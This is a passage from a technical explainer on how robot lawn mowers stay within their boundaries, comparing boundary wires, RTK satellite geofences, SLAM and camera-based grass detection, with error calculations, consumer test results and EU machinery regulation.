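B = 0.2 × I × x / (x² + h²)

The vertical component of the wire's magnetic field is zero directly above the wire and has opposite signs on the two sides. Changing the current changes the field's strength but does not move the point where the sign changes. A weak generator or a sensor that reads 10% low leaves the boundary in the same place.

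Stray fields can move that point only slightly. With a current of 150 milliamperes in the wire and a coil 10 centimetres above it, the field changes by about 0.003 microtesla for every millimetre the mower moves across the line. A stray field of 0.015 microtesla with the same code would therefore shift the boundary by only 5 millimetres, even though it is stronger than the field the loop produces in the middle of an average garden. With a geofence, an error of half a metre in the estimated position shifts the boundary by half a metre.

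## Satellite positioning and the stored boundary

A satellite-guided mower has no sensor that detects the boundary, so it can cross the real edge if either its calculated position or its stored boundary coordinates are wrong.

### From radio waves to centimetres

GPS and similar satellite systems, known collectively as GNSS, broadcast time-stamped radio signals. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Four distances are enough for the receiver to calculate its position and correct its own clock. Errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits, along with atmospheric delays, put the calculated position off by metres.

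In RTK, the reference station receives signals from the same satellites through nearly the same air, so its measurements contain nearly the same errors as the mower's. Subtracting one set of measurements from the other cancels most of these errors. Subtracting the resulting differences between pairs of satellites cancels the clock errors of the two receivers.

To reach centimetres, the receiver must also measure the radio wave that carries the time stamps. On the main GPS frequency, L1, one wavelength is about 19 centimetres, and a good receiver can measure its place within a wave to about 1% of that, or 2 millimetres. But each wave looks like the next, so the receiver doesn't know how many whole waves to add. After both subtractions, each pair of satellites gives an equation:

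λ × φ = ρ + λ × N + ε

Here λ is the wavelength, φ is the measured phase in wavelengths, ρ is the part that depends on the mower's position, N is an unknown whole number and ε is the remaining error.

*Robust Position Estimation by Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filter without Integer Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) describes the usual way to find N. The receiver first treats each N as a decimal number and estimates it from the time stamps and phases together. The position at this stage is called a "float" solution. The receiver then searches for the combination of whole numbers that best fits the estimates, and the position calculated from those numbers is called a "fixed" solution. Many receivers accept the best combination only if it fits clearly better than the second best.

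The Swiss company u-blox makes a receiver for this purpose, and the *ZED-F9P Integration manual* shows a robot mower among the receiver's typical uses. The receiver enters float mode soon after corrections start to arrive. Once it has resolved the whole numbers, it switches to fixed mode, which, according to the manual, gives centimetre-level accuracy relative to the station. If it loses track of too many signals, it drops back to float. It reports its mode with each position, so the mower's software can prevent mowing on a float solution.

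### Inside the polygon

The software stores the boundary as a polygon, a list of corner points joined by straight lines. To test whether a point is inside, it can draw a line from that point in any direction and count how many sides the line crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. The software must also check that the point is at least the required margin from the nearest side, because the proof of containment depends on this.

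Satellite positioning locates the antenna, and the front of the mower may be 40 centimetres ahead of it, so the software also needs the mower's heading to locate the front. A heading error of 5 degrees would move the calculated position of the front sideways by 3.5 centimetres.

This arithmetic is simple, and a computer can repeat it many times a second. Its inputs are the weak point. If the position is wrong by at most p and the stored boundary by at most m, then

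true distance to the edge ≥ calculated distance − p − m

If each of the two errors is 5 centimetres and the mower needs 15 centimetres to stop, the margin must be 25 centimetres. A better receiver can reduce the positioning error p while the mower is working, but it won't correct a stored boundary that was recorded inaccurately.

### Blocked sky

A tree or a house blocks signals from the satellites behind it. Whenever a signal breaks off, the receiver loses its count of the waves and has to find N again.

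Zhang, Ress and colleagues (2026), in *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments*, measured how much this matters in a Stuttgart park. They carried a receiver through the park twice, for 27 and 15 minutes, and held it still over 36 and 19 marked points. They had surveyed the points to better than a centimetre, mostly with an optical instrument, so the check didn't depend on the receiver they were testing. The receiver had a fixed solution only 54% of the time on the first walk and 40% on the second. Its errors grew to several metres near trees and facades, and to 10 to 40 metres where it had no usable signal.

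The park had a 30-metre underpass, which a garden is unlikely to have. The errors also include positions that the receiver had marked as imprecise, and a mower that uses only fixed solutions would have stopped for those. The study is therefore better evidence of how often such a mower would stop than of how often it would leave its permitted area.

Other measurements also show that positioning is far less accurate near trees than a specification for open sky suggests. For *Validation of Real-Time Kinematic (RTK) Devices on Sheep*, researchers carried a frame of RTK trackers across a field before fitting them to animals. Relative errors were below 10 centimetres in the open, but around 1 metre near trees or when the researchers' own bodies obstructed the trackers. A more expensive receiver may not solve the problem. *Performance Evaluation of Real-Time Kinematic Global Navigation Satellite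 System with Survey-Grade Receivers* tested professional equipment for 30 seconds per point in dense forest on fairly steep ground, and reported accuracy of about a metre or somewhat better.

Reception also changes from day to day. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) logged the satellite position of a small outdoor robot on two days in August. The receiver had no RTK correction for 3.6% of the recording time on the first day and 13.6% on the second. Another 0.8% of the second day's data was unusable, with errors of up to 33 metres.

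| Receiver status | Average horizontal accuracy | Average number of satellites |
|---|---|---|
| RTK fixed | 1.4 cm | 26 |
| RTK float | 9.0 cm | 25 |
| No RTK | 153 cm | 21 |

The satellite count is nearly the same for fixed and float solutions, so an owner who sees 25 satellites in an app can't conclude that the position is accurate to a centimetre. The accuracy figures are the receiver's own estimates, and they would not reveal a fixed solution based on the wrong whole numbers.

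Signal strength can also vary with the season. The American manufacturer Toro sells satellite-guided mowers for large areas of turf. The German edition of its operator's manual, the *Bedienerhandbuch*, warns that the signal may be stronger in winter, when the trees are bare, than in summer, when the mower has to work. An installer who surveys a site in February could approve an edge that the mower can't use in June. When the signal is too weak for navigation, Toro's mower restarts its receiver after 5 minutes, turns round after 30 minutes to give its antenna a better view, and raises an alarm after 3 hours.

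### Lost corrections

The station's corrections reach the mower by radio, Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network, and this link can fail even when satellite reception is good. The receiver can keep using the last corrections for a while, because the errors they describe change slowly. By default, u-blox's receiver discards them after 60 seconds to prevent "grossly misleading" positions.

At 0.4 metres per second, a mower covers 24 metres in those 60 seconds. If the corrections count as a signal the mower needs to recognise its working area, the safety standard allows it only 1 metre. A position based on corrections half a minute old can still be accurate to centimetres, so driving on isn't necessarily reckless. But the mower's own software still needs a rule for when to stop, rather than relying on the receiver's default setting. The receiver outputs the age of the corrections, so the manufacturer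 can set a shorter limit. Toro's mower stops when its connection to the station breaks.

### Reflections and wrong whole numbers

A wall can do more harm by reflecting a signal than by blocking it. Suppose a satellite is 45 degrees above the horizon, straight out from a house wall, and the mower is 3 metres from the wall. The reflected signal travels about 4.2 metres further than the direct one. If the antenna receives both and the reflection is weaker, the phase shifts by at most a quarter of a wavelength, or about 5 centimetres, but the distance calculated from the time stamps can be wrong by metres. If something blocks the direct signal and only the reflection arrives, the measured distance is too long by the full 4.2 metres.

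Either case can lead the receiver to choose the wrong N. *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025) notes that bad distance measurements are especially harmful at start-up and after a signal outage, because the receiver then uses them to estimate N from scratch. A mower that has just come out from under a tree beside a house is in this situation.

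If N is wrong by one, the distance on L1 is wrong by 19 centimetres. The position error may be smaller or several times larger, depending on how many values of N are wrong and where the satellites are. The receiver still reports "fixed" and can keep the wrong value for as long as it tracks the signal, so averaging the positions over a few seconds doesn't help. As the satellites move, the wrong value fits the measurements less and less well, and the receiver may eventually reject it, but by then a mower could have cut several strips on the wrong side of the boundary.

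*SN-ASMO* (2026), a theoretical work on satellite navigation, gives a standard formula for the chance of finding every whole number correctly when the receiver resolves them one after another:

P = the product, over all the numbers, of [2 × Φ(1 / (2σ)) − 1]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is each number's uncertainty, measured in wavelengths, given the numbers already resolved. For ten numbers, the chance of at least one mistake is about 6 in a million if σ is 0.1 for each, and about 12% if σ is 0.2.

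The formula assumes that the errors scatter evenly around zero, and a reflection breaks that assumption. If σ is 0.1 and a reflection shifts one estimate by 0.3 wavelengths, the chance of getting that number wrong rises from less than one in a million to 2.3%. The reflection does not change the spread of the estimate, so the receiver may assign the result the same confidence as before.

A designer can reduce wrong fixes by setting a stricter test for accepting one, but the mower will then spend more time waiting for a fixed solution. *SN-ASMO* treats a wrong fix as far worse than staying in float mode, and argues that a higher rate of fixes is no improvement if it comes with more wrong ones. That seems right for a mower beside a pool, though the company that sells it hears more complaints about unmown lawns. Yarbo, which makes tracked yard robots, has tightened its rules to filter out reflected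 signals and block what it calls false RTK states.

Measuring how often fixes are wrong requires a reference that doesn't depend on satellites at that spot. Zhang and colleagues had one, but they reported the size of the errors, not the share of fixed solutions that were wrong. *ForVis* (2026), a set of recordings from drone flights in forests, uses fixed solutions as the true position over meadows and above the canopy. It treats them as too unreliable for that purpose under the canopy, where the receiver still occasionally reported a fix.

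### A reference station that moves

RTK measures the mower's position relative to the station. The software then adds the station's stored coordinates to get the mower's position on the map. If someone moves the station half a metre east without updating those coordinates, every calculated position is half a metre too far west. The whole boundary therefore shifts half a metre east, and on that side of the lawn the mower cuts half a metre past the intended edge.

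Any error in the base station's position passes directly to the moving receiver, u-blox confirms. The signal still looks normal, because the satellites are in view, the corrections arrive and the solution is fixed. The u-blox station compares its stored coordinates with a rough position it calculates itself, but it issues a warning only when the two differ by more than about 50 metres, so a shift of half a metre would not trigger one.

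The station can also move by accident. If it stands on a 3-metre pole that starts to lean by 2 degrees, it shifts by 10 centimetres. Husqvarna's *EPOS® RS 4G*, the manual for one of the company's stations, forbids mounting the station on a flagpole for this reason. It also advises owners who take the station down to leave the bracket in place, so that they can return the station to the same position.

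Restarting a base station can shift positions even if the station hasn't moved. Rasmus, in *GPS coordinates shift after reboot of base station (RTK Surveyor kit)*, described a solar-powered farm tractor that had followed stored paths for three years. After the station restarted, all the paths were about 0.6 metres off, though the tractor's receiver still reported RTK accuracy. The station had probably re-estimated its own coordinates and got a slightly different result. A bigger antenna didn't help, and the farm eventually corrected the incoming positions to match the previous year's reference point. This is a single case with home-built software, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the software.

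One station can serve several mowers. Toro allows an unlimited number within 15 kilometres when the corrections travel over the mobile network. If the station shifted, all their boundaries would shift with it, a common-cause failure that neighbouring gardens with separate boundary wires don't have. Husqvarna also offers corrections through its cloud service in some markets, so the garden doesn't need a station pole, but the mower then depends on an outside network.

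Manufacturers mostly rely on the owner to prevent the problem. Mammotion's *What will happen if I move the RTK reference station* and Ecovacs' *Can I change the location of RTK station?* tell owners to map the lawn again if the station moves. Husqvarna's *When and how to reinstall EPOS® or the reference station* says that a replacement station must go in exactly the same spot, or the owner must redo every work area and stay-out zone. These instructions work only if the owner notices that the station has moved and realizes that this affects the map. A gardener might knock the pole with a ladder without noticing that it moved or connecting the move with the map.

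The mower can check for a shift when it docks, because the charging station's place on the map is known. If the position it calculates there is half a metre out, something has moved. Sunseeker's *How to solve "Robot out of work zone"?* says that the mower must start from its charging station after the reference station is moved, which suggests such a check or correction. Segway Navimow's *What should I do if the App says the charging station* deals with an app message that the antenna or charging station has moved, so at least some mowers alert the owner to a shift that could otherwise go unnoticed. Toro's mower also stops if it detects a change in its settings, such as the station's position. That would catch new coordinates in the software, but perhaps not a leaning pole.

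### A badly recorded boundary

A constant position error does no harm if it was already there when the owner recorded the boundary. A station whose coordinates are 3 metres wrong shifts the map and the mower's position by the same 3 metres, so the two errors cancel. The mower can leave its permitted area if the error changes between recording and mowing.

A temporary positioning error during recording becomes a permanent error in the stored boundary. If the receiver has a wrong fix while the owner drives the mower past a wall, that stretch of the boundary may be 40 centimetres off. The mower may then cut the flower bed on later days even when it locates itself perfectly, because it is following the faulty boundary. The error does at least stay in one place, as it would with a badly laid wire.

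John Deere, which makes self-steering tractors, rates a field boundary by its worst segment. A recording doesn't meet its requirements for autonomous work if the operator changes reference stations partway, or if the field is within 30 kilometres of a geological fault line. Toro does not store a point when the signal is too weak, and after the boundary is recorded, the mower drives it so that a technician can confirm it. Both companies' procedures are stricter than having a homeowner steer the mower round the lawn once with a phone.

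The spacing of the points matters on curves. If an owner records points 2 metres apart around a pond with a radius of 3 metres, the straight lines between them run up to 17 centimetres closer to the water than the curve does, and the mower may use that strip.

Software can also redraw the boundary after the owner has recorded it. If the mower drives where it shouldn't while the map shows it inside the boundary, Sunseeker tells owners to try turning off its "AI optimized boundary" function and to adjust the map. Sunseeker's *How to solve the problem of map on the app* tells those who used the function during mapping to redo the boundary by hand. A feature that makes set-up easier can therefore add to m, the map error, even when the owner recorded the boundary correctly.

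### Thirty metres without satellites

When a mower loses its satellite fix, it can continue by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its wheel turns and motion sensors. Yarbo says its improved method drifts by about 1% of the distance travelled, or 1 metre after 100 metres.

Drift of 1% of the distance travelled uses up a 0.3-metre margin after 30 metres, or 75 seconds at 0.4 metres per second. But the margin must also cover the error in the mower's last fixed position and the distance it needs to stop. If these are 5 and 15 centimetres, only 10 centimetres remain for drift, and the mower uses them up after 10 metres, or 25 seconds.

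A figure of 1% also requires an accurate heading. A constant error of 1 degree puts a mower 52 centimetres to one side after 30 metres in a straight line. Much of that error cancels out if the mower drives back and forth in strips, so the total depends on the route as well as the distance. Errors from slipping wheels cancel less completely, and Yarbo planned to add a camera-based method to detect slipping.

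Yarbo lets owners choose in the app how far the robot may travel without RTK. An owner whose robot keeps stopping under trees could set 100 metres, which by the company's own figure means accepting an error of 1 metre. Zhang and colleagues found much less drift, about 0.25% of the distance, when lidar filled the gaps between fixes. However, they calculated that figure after the walk, using fixes from both before and after each gap, whereas a mower in the middle of a gap has only the earlier ones.

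### Why "accurate to 2 cm" is not enough

Suppose a mower's position error is typically 2 centimetres, but 0.1% of the time a wrong fix puts it 50 centimetres out. The wrong fixes leave the typical error unchanged and raise even the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, only to about 2.5 centimetres. Yet in a season of 600 hours, the mower spends 36 minutes with its boundary half a metre out. If all its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, an error of 50 centimetres would practically never happen.

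Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades under the name integrity, which concerns whether a navigation system gives warning when nobody should rely on it. Four quantities define it:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
- The protection level is an upper bound on the current error, which the system recalculates as conditions change.
- The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds its bound without a warning.
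- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between a dangerous error and the warning.

The system may be used only while the protection level is below the alert limit. For a mower, the alert limit would be the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance, so it would shrink as the mower approached a pond. The time to alert would also have to be short, because a mower drives 2.4 metres in the 6 seconds that aviation accepts for some landing approaches.

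u-blox's *ZED-F9P module* (2021) applies the idea to robot mowers. The mower carries on as planned while its distance from a forbidden zone is greater than the protection level. If the protection level grows until it reaches into the zone, or if the receiver can't supply one, the mower interrupts its work and can, for example, go back to the last position it trusted. This is a better rule than a fixed margin, because the mower keeps further from the edge when reception is poor.

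However, u-blox's protection level holds with 95% confidence. At one position per second, the true error may exceed it up to 180 times an hour, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description of such cases as "extremely rare". Most of these errors would be harmless, but aviation standards for precision landings allow an undetected dangerous error only about twice in ten million approaches. The older accuracy estimate that u-blox uses for comparison holds with only 68% confidence.

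*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) warns that methods from open-sky aviation don't transfer directly to ground vehicles in cities, where buildings often corrupt several signals at once. A method that looks for one bad satellite among many good ones can fail when half the satellites are bad. *Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy* (2026) found that a receiver's reported uncertainty on inland waterways broadly rose and fell with its errors, but cautions against treating the reported figure as a validated limit.

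*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on positioning in road tunnels, sets a sensible standard for claims of integrity. Anyone making one should show how often the bound on position error holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alarm. A mower manufacturer could measure all three by driving its mowers beside walls and trees while an optical instrument tracks them.

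### What manufacturers tell owners

Manufacturers acknowledge on their support pages that mowers cross mapped boundaries. Roborock tells owners of two models that uneven ground, wet grass or slippery surfaces can make a mower slip or drift outside the boundary, and that buildings, dense trees and tall fences can weaken the RTK signal. Yarbo lists among its known problems that robots drifted off course and hit things such as flower beds outside the intended boundary. Sunseeker's support page for the error "Robot out of work zone" includes a moved station and an obstructed signal among the possible causes.

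These accounts show which kinds of failure happen, but not how often. A company writes a support page because customers ask about a problem, and the page doesn't include the number of mowers that ran without one. Slipping on wet grass is also not unique to mowers that use geofences.

Research on mowers has not filled the gap, even where the equipment would have allowed it. For *Tracking Long-Distance Systematic Trajectories of Different Robot Mower Patterns* (2025), researchers at the University of Pisa fitted an RTK tracker to mowers on plots of 254 square metres from July to October 2024. They compared three mowing patterns at two cutting heights, with three repetitions. The mowers averaged 0.46 metres per second and covered about 97% to 99% of the grass, depending on the pattern. The study measured coverage, overlap and turning times but not boundary crossings, and its software discarded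 low-accuracy positions. Discarding them is reasonable in a study of cutting, but a study of containment would most need data from the moments when positioning was poor.

The distance a manufacturer requires between a geofence and a hazard may be the clearest sign of how far it trusts the geofence. Toro requires at least 8 metres between the stored boundary and a road or water, and 9 metres where the ground slopes down to the water. That is far more than the few centimetres of error in a good RTK position, and close to the 5 to 10 metres that Toro gives for ordinary GPS. Where there isn't enough room, the owner must install a physical barrier at least 15 centimetres high. The manual's general safety rules also accept a boundary wire in place of the 8 metres, and Toro recommends wire where satellite reception is too poor. Its machines are built for sports grounds and golf ranges, which have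 room for these distances. A square lawn of 100 square metres is 10 metres wide, so under Toro's rule a household with a pond at the edge of the grass would need a barrier or a wire.

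## Cameras, lidar and learned boundaries

Cameras and lidar still work where trees and walls block satellite signals. Some mowers use them only for localisation. The software matches the sensor data to a map, calculates a position and compares it with a stored boundary. Other mowers store no boundary. A trained model labels each camera image as grass or something else, and the mower turns where the grass ends. A mower with a map leaves its working area if its calculated position or its map is wrong. A mower that relies on recognising grass can leave even when the model labels every image correctly, because the grass may continue past the edge of the working area.

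### How a mower maps a garden

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is a method for mapping an unfamiliar place and finding one's position in it at the same time. Consumer Reports lists the camera version, vSLAM, among the technologies in newer mowers. The mower needs its position to draw the map and needs the map to find its position, so the software improves both in small steps:

1. It predicts the mower's new position from its wheel turns and motion sensors.
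2. It picks out features in the latest camera image or lidar scan, such as the corner of a shed, and matches them to features on the map.
3. It works out where the mower must be for those features to appear as they do, and corrects the prediction.
4. It adds new features to the map and starts again.

A lidar mower can also match whole scans to its map. The software pairs each measured point with the nearest point on the map, shifts and turns the scan to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats this until the scan hardly moves.

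Cameras measure distance less evenly than lidar. Two cameras side by side get it from the shift of an object between their images. If Z is the distance, b the gap between the cameras, f the focal length in pixels and δ the error in measuring the shift, the error in the distance is about

ΔZ = Z² × δ / (f × b)

With cameras 6 centimetres apart, a focal length of 700 pixels and an error of a quarter of a pixel, the measured distance to a tree is wrong by about 2 centimetres at 2 metres and 60 centimetres at 10 metres. The tree's direction is still useful at 10 metres, but a camera mower in the middle of a large lawn has less information about its position than one beside the house.

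Every step adds a small error, so the estimated position drifts, as it does when a satellite-guided mower counts wheel turns under a tree. The mower can correct the drift by returning to a known place. If it drives 60 metres round the edge of a lawn and drifts by 0.5%, its estimated position is 30 centimetres out when it gets back to its charging station. Once the software recognises the station, it can spread the correction back along the route, shifting the halfway point by about 15 centimetres. Engineers call this loop closure. If the owner recorded the boundary on that drive, the software has to shift the boundary too, or it will no longer match the map.

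A robot can also plan its route to correct drift in its position estimate. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a method by Kim and Eustice that weighs a detour to a feature-rich place against the uncertainty of the robot's position. A mower could likewise detour past the house wall before its likely position error exceeded its margin.

### Places that look alike and places that change

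Loop closure does harm when the mower mistakes one place for another. *Semantic Landmark Particle Filter for Robot Localisation in Vineyards* (2026) studied this problem in a vineyard with ten rows, each about 17 metres long and 2.5 metres apart. A robot that mistakes its row for the next one is 2.5 metres from its calculated position, however well it follows the row. The researchers recorded camera images and lidar scans and used RTK as the reference. They tested their method on only two drives, too few to show how often such mistakes happen. In a garden, identical fence panels or raised beds could cause the same confusion.

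A single false match can distort the whole map, because the software usually chooses the positions that minimise the sum of the squared disagreements. Squaring makes a 2.5-metre disagreement count 2,500 times as much as a 5-centimetre one. A good program therefore rejects matches that contradict the mower's recent movement. If the mower has driven 20 metres since its last reliable position and drifts by at most 1%, its estimated position is off by at most 20 centimetres, so a match that puts it 2.5 metres away must be false. This check fails if someone has carried the mower across the lawn.

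The kiwifruit study lists automatic recovery from errors among the open problems of SLAM. It also recommends basing maps meant for later use on more permanent features, because people, vehicles and bins move and plants grow. In a garden, that means house walls and tree trunks rather than flowers and hedges.

Suppose a mower maps a garden in April, and by July the hedge has grown 20 centimetres towards the lawn. If the software relies on that hedge alone, it estimates that the mower is 20 centimetres closer to the hedge side than it really is. The mower then turns early on that side, which is harmless, but goes 20 centimetres too far on the opposite side. The error is silent because the mower has a clear view and a good match to its map throughout. Features on the house wall would reveal the error if the software gave them enough weight.

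Recent accuracy figures are encouraging but come from easier settings. In *AgriSense* (2026), a robot located itself by lidar and motion sensors while driving 151 metres through a simulated greenhouse. Its root-mean-square error was 5.3 centimetres. The error stayed within 9.9 centimetres for 95% of the ten-minute drive and was larger for about 30 seconds in total. The study shows the full error history because an average would hide these short periods. In the Stuttgart park, the lidar drift measured by Zhang and colleagues would total 38 centimetres over the same distance. The two figures come from different systems and were calculated differently, but a buyer should give more weight to the park figure.

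### Telling grass from everything else

A mower that recognises grass does not need to track its position. Researchers tried simple cues first. *System-Level Development of a User-Integrated Semi-Autonomous Lawn Mowing System* (2019) describes a cheap, fast method that detected grass by its texture, but poor light or blur could bias the results. A later version used Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction, and was much less affected by changes in light. Another device, listed in *Edge Coverage Path Planning for Robot Mowing* (2022), shone a line of infrared light on the ground and photographed it through a matching filter.

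Neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit labelled examples, have proved more accurate. *Image Processing Failure and Deep Learning Success in Lawn Measurement* (Wilkins, Nguyen and Rahmani, 2020) reports that a network measured lawn area with 94% to 97% accuracy, against 80% to 87% for a method that separated the lawn by brightness or colour. *Deep Learning Based Robot for Automatically Picking up Garbage on the Grass* (2019) describes a robot that steered by using a network to divide the ground into regions.

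A modern mower can turn an image into a boundary as follows. The network gives each pixel a score z, where a high score means grass, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The software treats pixels with a p above a threshold as grass, then works out where each pixel lies on the ground. If the camera is at height h and a pixel points at an angle α below the horizontal, its distance along the ground is h / tan α. When too little grass remains in the strip ahead, the mower turns.

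Small movements of a mower's camera can make its distance estimates wrong. If the camera is 25 centimetres above the ground and the mower's nose dips by 1 degree, an edge 93 centimetres away seems to be 1 metre away, and one 2.5 metres away seems to be 3 metres away, unless the software corrects for the dip. Because the error grows with distance, the mower is safer deciding close to the edge, as long as it still has room to stop.

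The threshold determines which mistakes are more common. With a high threshold, the mower turns away from brown patches and leaves them uncut. With a low one, it cuts the brown patches but may also drive onto a mossy path, which breaches the boundary.

The lawn's appearance to a camera changes from hour to hour with light and weather. In low sun, a shadow across the lawn can look like an edge, and a pale path can look golden. Autumn leaves may cover the lawn, the path and the flower bed between them, hiding the boundaries. Snow hides them more completely, though a mower would only be running in snow if it had been left on its automatic schedule. Some edges are hard to detect in any weather, such as where a lawn runs into meadow or a pond is covered in duckweed.

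The model can be most confident about things that were absent from its training images. A very simple model might multiply the greenness of a patch by a fixed weight. Ordinary lawn gets a score of 4, which converts to 98.2% confidence. Artificial turf twice as green gets a score of 8, or 99.97%, even though it is less like the training images. Real networks are far more complicated, but they can fail in the same way because training rewards them for separating the examples they have, not for detecting things absent from those examples.

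An accuracy of 97% is also a poor measure of how well a system finds the boundary. On a square lawn of 100 square metres, a 3% error covers 3 square metres. Spread evenly around the edge, that is a strip 7.5 centimetres wide, which hardly matters. But the error could also be a single patch 2 metres across, the size of a small pond.

*Eyes on the Grass* (2025) used a network already trained to distinguish plant species to control a mower's blades and protect plant diversity. The network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the mower switched its blades off where those numbers varied widely. On a mock-up lawn, the mower consistently spared the imitation flowers. The variation in the numbers also correlated clearly with experts' ratings of diversity on several sets of lawn images. The researchers did not measure whether the mower stayed on the lawn.

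### What consumer tests found

Stiftung Warentest's 2024 test of eight robot mowers included two camera models, from Einhell and Worx. According to Jungfer (2024), in *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*, the testers called both "blind in one eye". The two mowers had trouble whenever the border around the lawn was too narrow. The testers also reported that a camera mower kept heading for the neighbour's lawn, and Jungfer supposes that only the fence stopped it.

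Wired mowers had problems in that test too. According to the magazine's summary, quoted by Galaxus (2024), almost all the mowers could manage a small, even area, but many failed on uneven ground, around beds and trees, or on narrow strips of lawn. For containment, the trouble with borders is more serious than an uncut strip, because the border was the only thing marking where the two camera mowers should stop.

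A year later the German magazine *selbst ist der Mann* tested eight wire-free mowers. Galaxus' *Robot mower tested* (2025) lists Einhell's camera mower, the Freelexo Cam 500, in seventh place with 76 points out of 100. The winner, the Segway Navimow i105E, scored 84 and the last-placed model 37. One device failed on safety. Six of the eight were within six points of each other, and we cannot tell from an overall score whether the Einhell had become better at narrow borders.

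In 2026, Consumer Reports tested nine wire-free mowers on a lawn of about 195 square metres with flower beds, a patio, a narrow path, a tree and a fence. The testers checked whether each mower recognised toys, piles of leaves and animals, and also tried damp grass and slopes. They do not mention a neighbouring lawn in their description, although the camera mower in Stiftung Warentest's test had kept heading for one. A test without a fence to stop the mower would be easy to add. A tester could mark a line across an open lawn with string, set it as the boundary in whatever way the mower's manual allows, remove the string and count how often the mower crosses the line.

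### The neighbour's lawn

If two neighbouring lawns meet without a fence and the same grass grows on both, a mower that detects grass by camera can drive from one onto the other. Its model has labelled every image correctly, but the mower has no permission to be there. A property line is a legal boundary recorded in a land register, and nothing on the ground has to mark it.

Better image recognition cannot keep a mower inside its permitted area where the grass looks the same on both sides of the boundary. More training images would only make the model better at recognizing grass. It must still give the same output for identical images, so on one side of the boundary it will be wrong about whether the mower may go there.

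Averaging over many frames (single images) doesn't keep the mower off a neighbour's lawn either. If a detector mistakes paving for grass in 5% of frames, and each mistake is independent of the others, a mower that goes by the majority of nine frames makes that mistake about once in 30,000 decisions. But if the detector recognises real grass in 97% of frames, the same majority vote classifies the neighbour's lawn as grass more than 99.999% of the time, which makes the mower more likely to cross onto it.

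The same thing happens with the position of an edge. Let each frame give

measured distance = true distance + b + ε

where b is an error common to all the frames and ε is a random error that differs from one to the next. Averaging n frames divides the spread of the random error by √n and leaves b as it was. With a random error of 10 centimetres, 25 frames reduce it to 2 centimetres. But if a shadow makes the edge appear 30 centimetres too far away, it is still 30 centimetres too far away after 25 frames. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart usually share the same light and the same view, so much of the error in a real garden belongs to b.

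A lidar might help at the shadow, because it measures the kerb's height instead of its brightness. It would not help at the neighbour's lawn, where it would detect flat ground covered in grass, as the camera does. The mower needs information from outside the image, which could come from a fence, a magnetic strip, a wire or a boundary the owner has stored. Some apps notify the owner when the mower leaves its mowing area, according to Consumer Reports, but software can only do that if it has a mowing area to compare with the mower's position.

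If a mower may move only where both its geofence and its grass detector allow, the detector adds protection only at edges where the grass ends. If each check independently fails once in 100 approaches to a paved road, both fail together once in 10,000. At the boundary with a neighbour's lawn, there is grass on both sides, so the detector never stops the mower. The mower therefore crosses once in 100 approaches, as often as with the geofence alone. An engineer who tests the combination beside a road will overestimate how well it works beside another lawn.

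### What a manufacturer can promise about a detector

A manufacturer can promise a tested error rate, but the number of images makes the test look stronger than it is. Suppose a detector makes no dangerous mistake in 10,000 images from 20 gardens. If mistakes depend mainly on the garden, because one has a mossy path and another a green pond, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 10,000. The tester can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of gardens would cause a dangerous mistake. Even that assumes the 20 gardens are a random sample of customers' gardens, tested in every season when customers will use the mower.

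A second possible promise is that the mower stops when the input is unfamiliar. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. Beyond a set distance, the mower stops. *Eyes on the Grass* used a related measure, the average distance from the centre, to find varied vegetation, which suggests that a harmless flowery corner can look as unusual as a hazard. At ten frames a second, a false alarm in 1% of frames means 360 an hour, so the software would have to wait for several in a row while the mower kept moving. The method also assumes that dangerous scenes look unusual. Artificial turf may well look unusual, but the neighbour's lawn looks like the permitted one.

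Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a firmer guarantee for a narrower claim. The manufacturer collects n images of ground that is not grass, none of them used in training, and notes the model's p for each. To limit the error to a share a, it sorts these values from low to high and sets the threshold at number k, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

With 999 images and a limit of 1%, k is 990, so the threshold is the 990th value. The next image of non-grass then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold and passing for grass. This holds for any model, but a poor model's threshold will be so high that the mower leaves much of the lawn uncut.

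The guarantee holds only if the next image comes from the same mixture of scenes as the 999, so images collected in June give no guarantee for November. The 1% is also an average over all non-grass scenes. If one image in 100 shows a pond with duckweed, the detector can get every pond wrong and stay within the limit. A separate threshold test for ponds would fix this, but somebody has to think of ponds first. The guarantee also doesn't cover the neighbour's lawn, which the detector should label as grass.

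### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon treat some learned detectors more strictly than ordinary software. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market before that date stay under the directive, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, so shops can still sell their 2026 stock of mowers in spring 2027.

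Robot mowers almost certainly fall under the regulation, which defines machinery broadly as linked parts, at least one of them moving, that have a drive system and are joined for a specific application. The regulation protects consumers as well as professional users, according to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency. iTeh's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A3:2021* (2021) also links the robot mower standard to the old directive. The law exempts some household appliances, but according to the European Commission's guide to the directive, that exemption covers only housekeeping machines, not electric garden machinery.

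For most machines, manufacturers can assess conformity themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which an outside body must make the assessment. One covers safety components that use machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour, and another covers machines with such systems built in. A lidar mower that finds its position by geometry, without a trained model, would not fall into either category.

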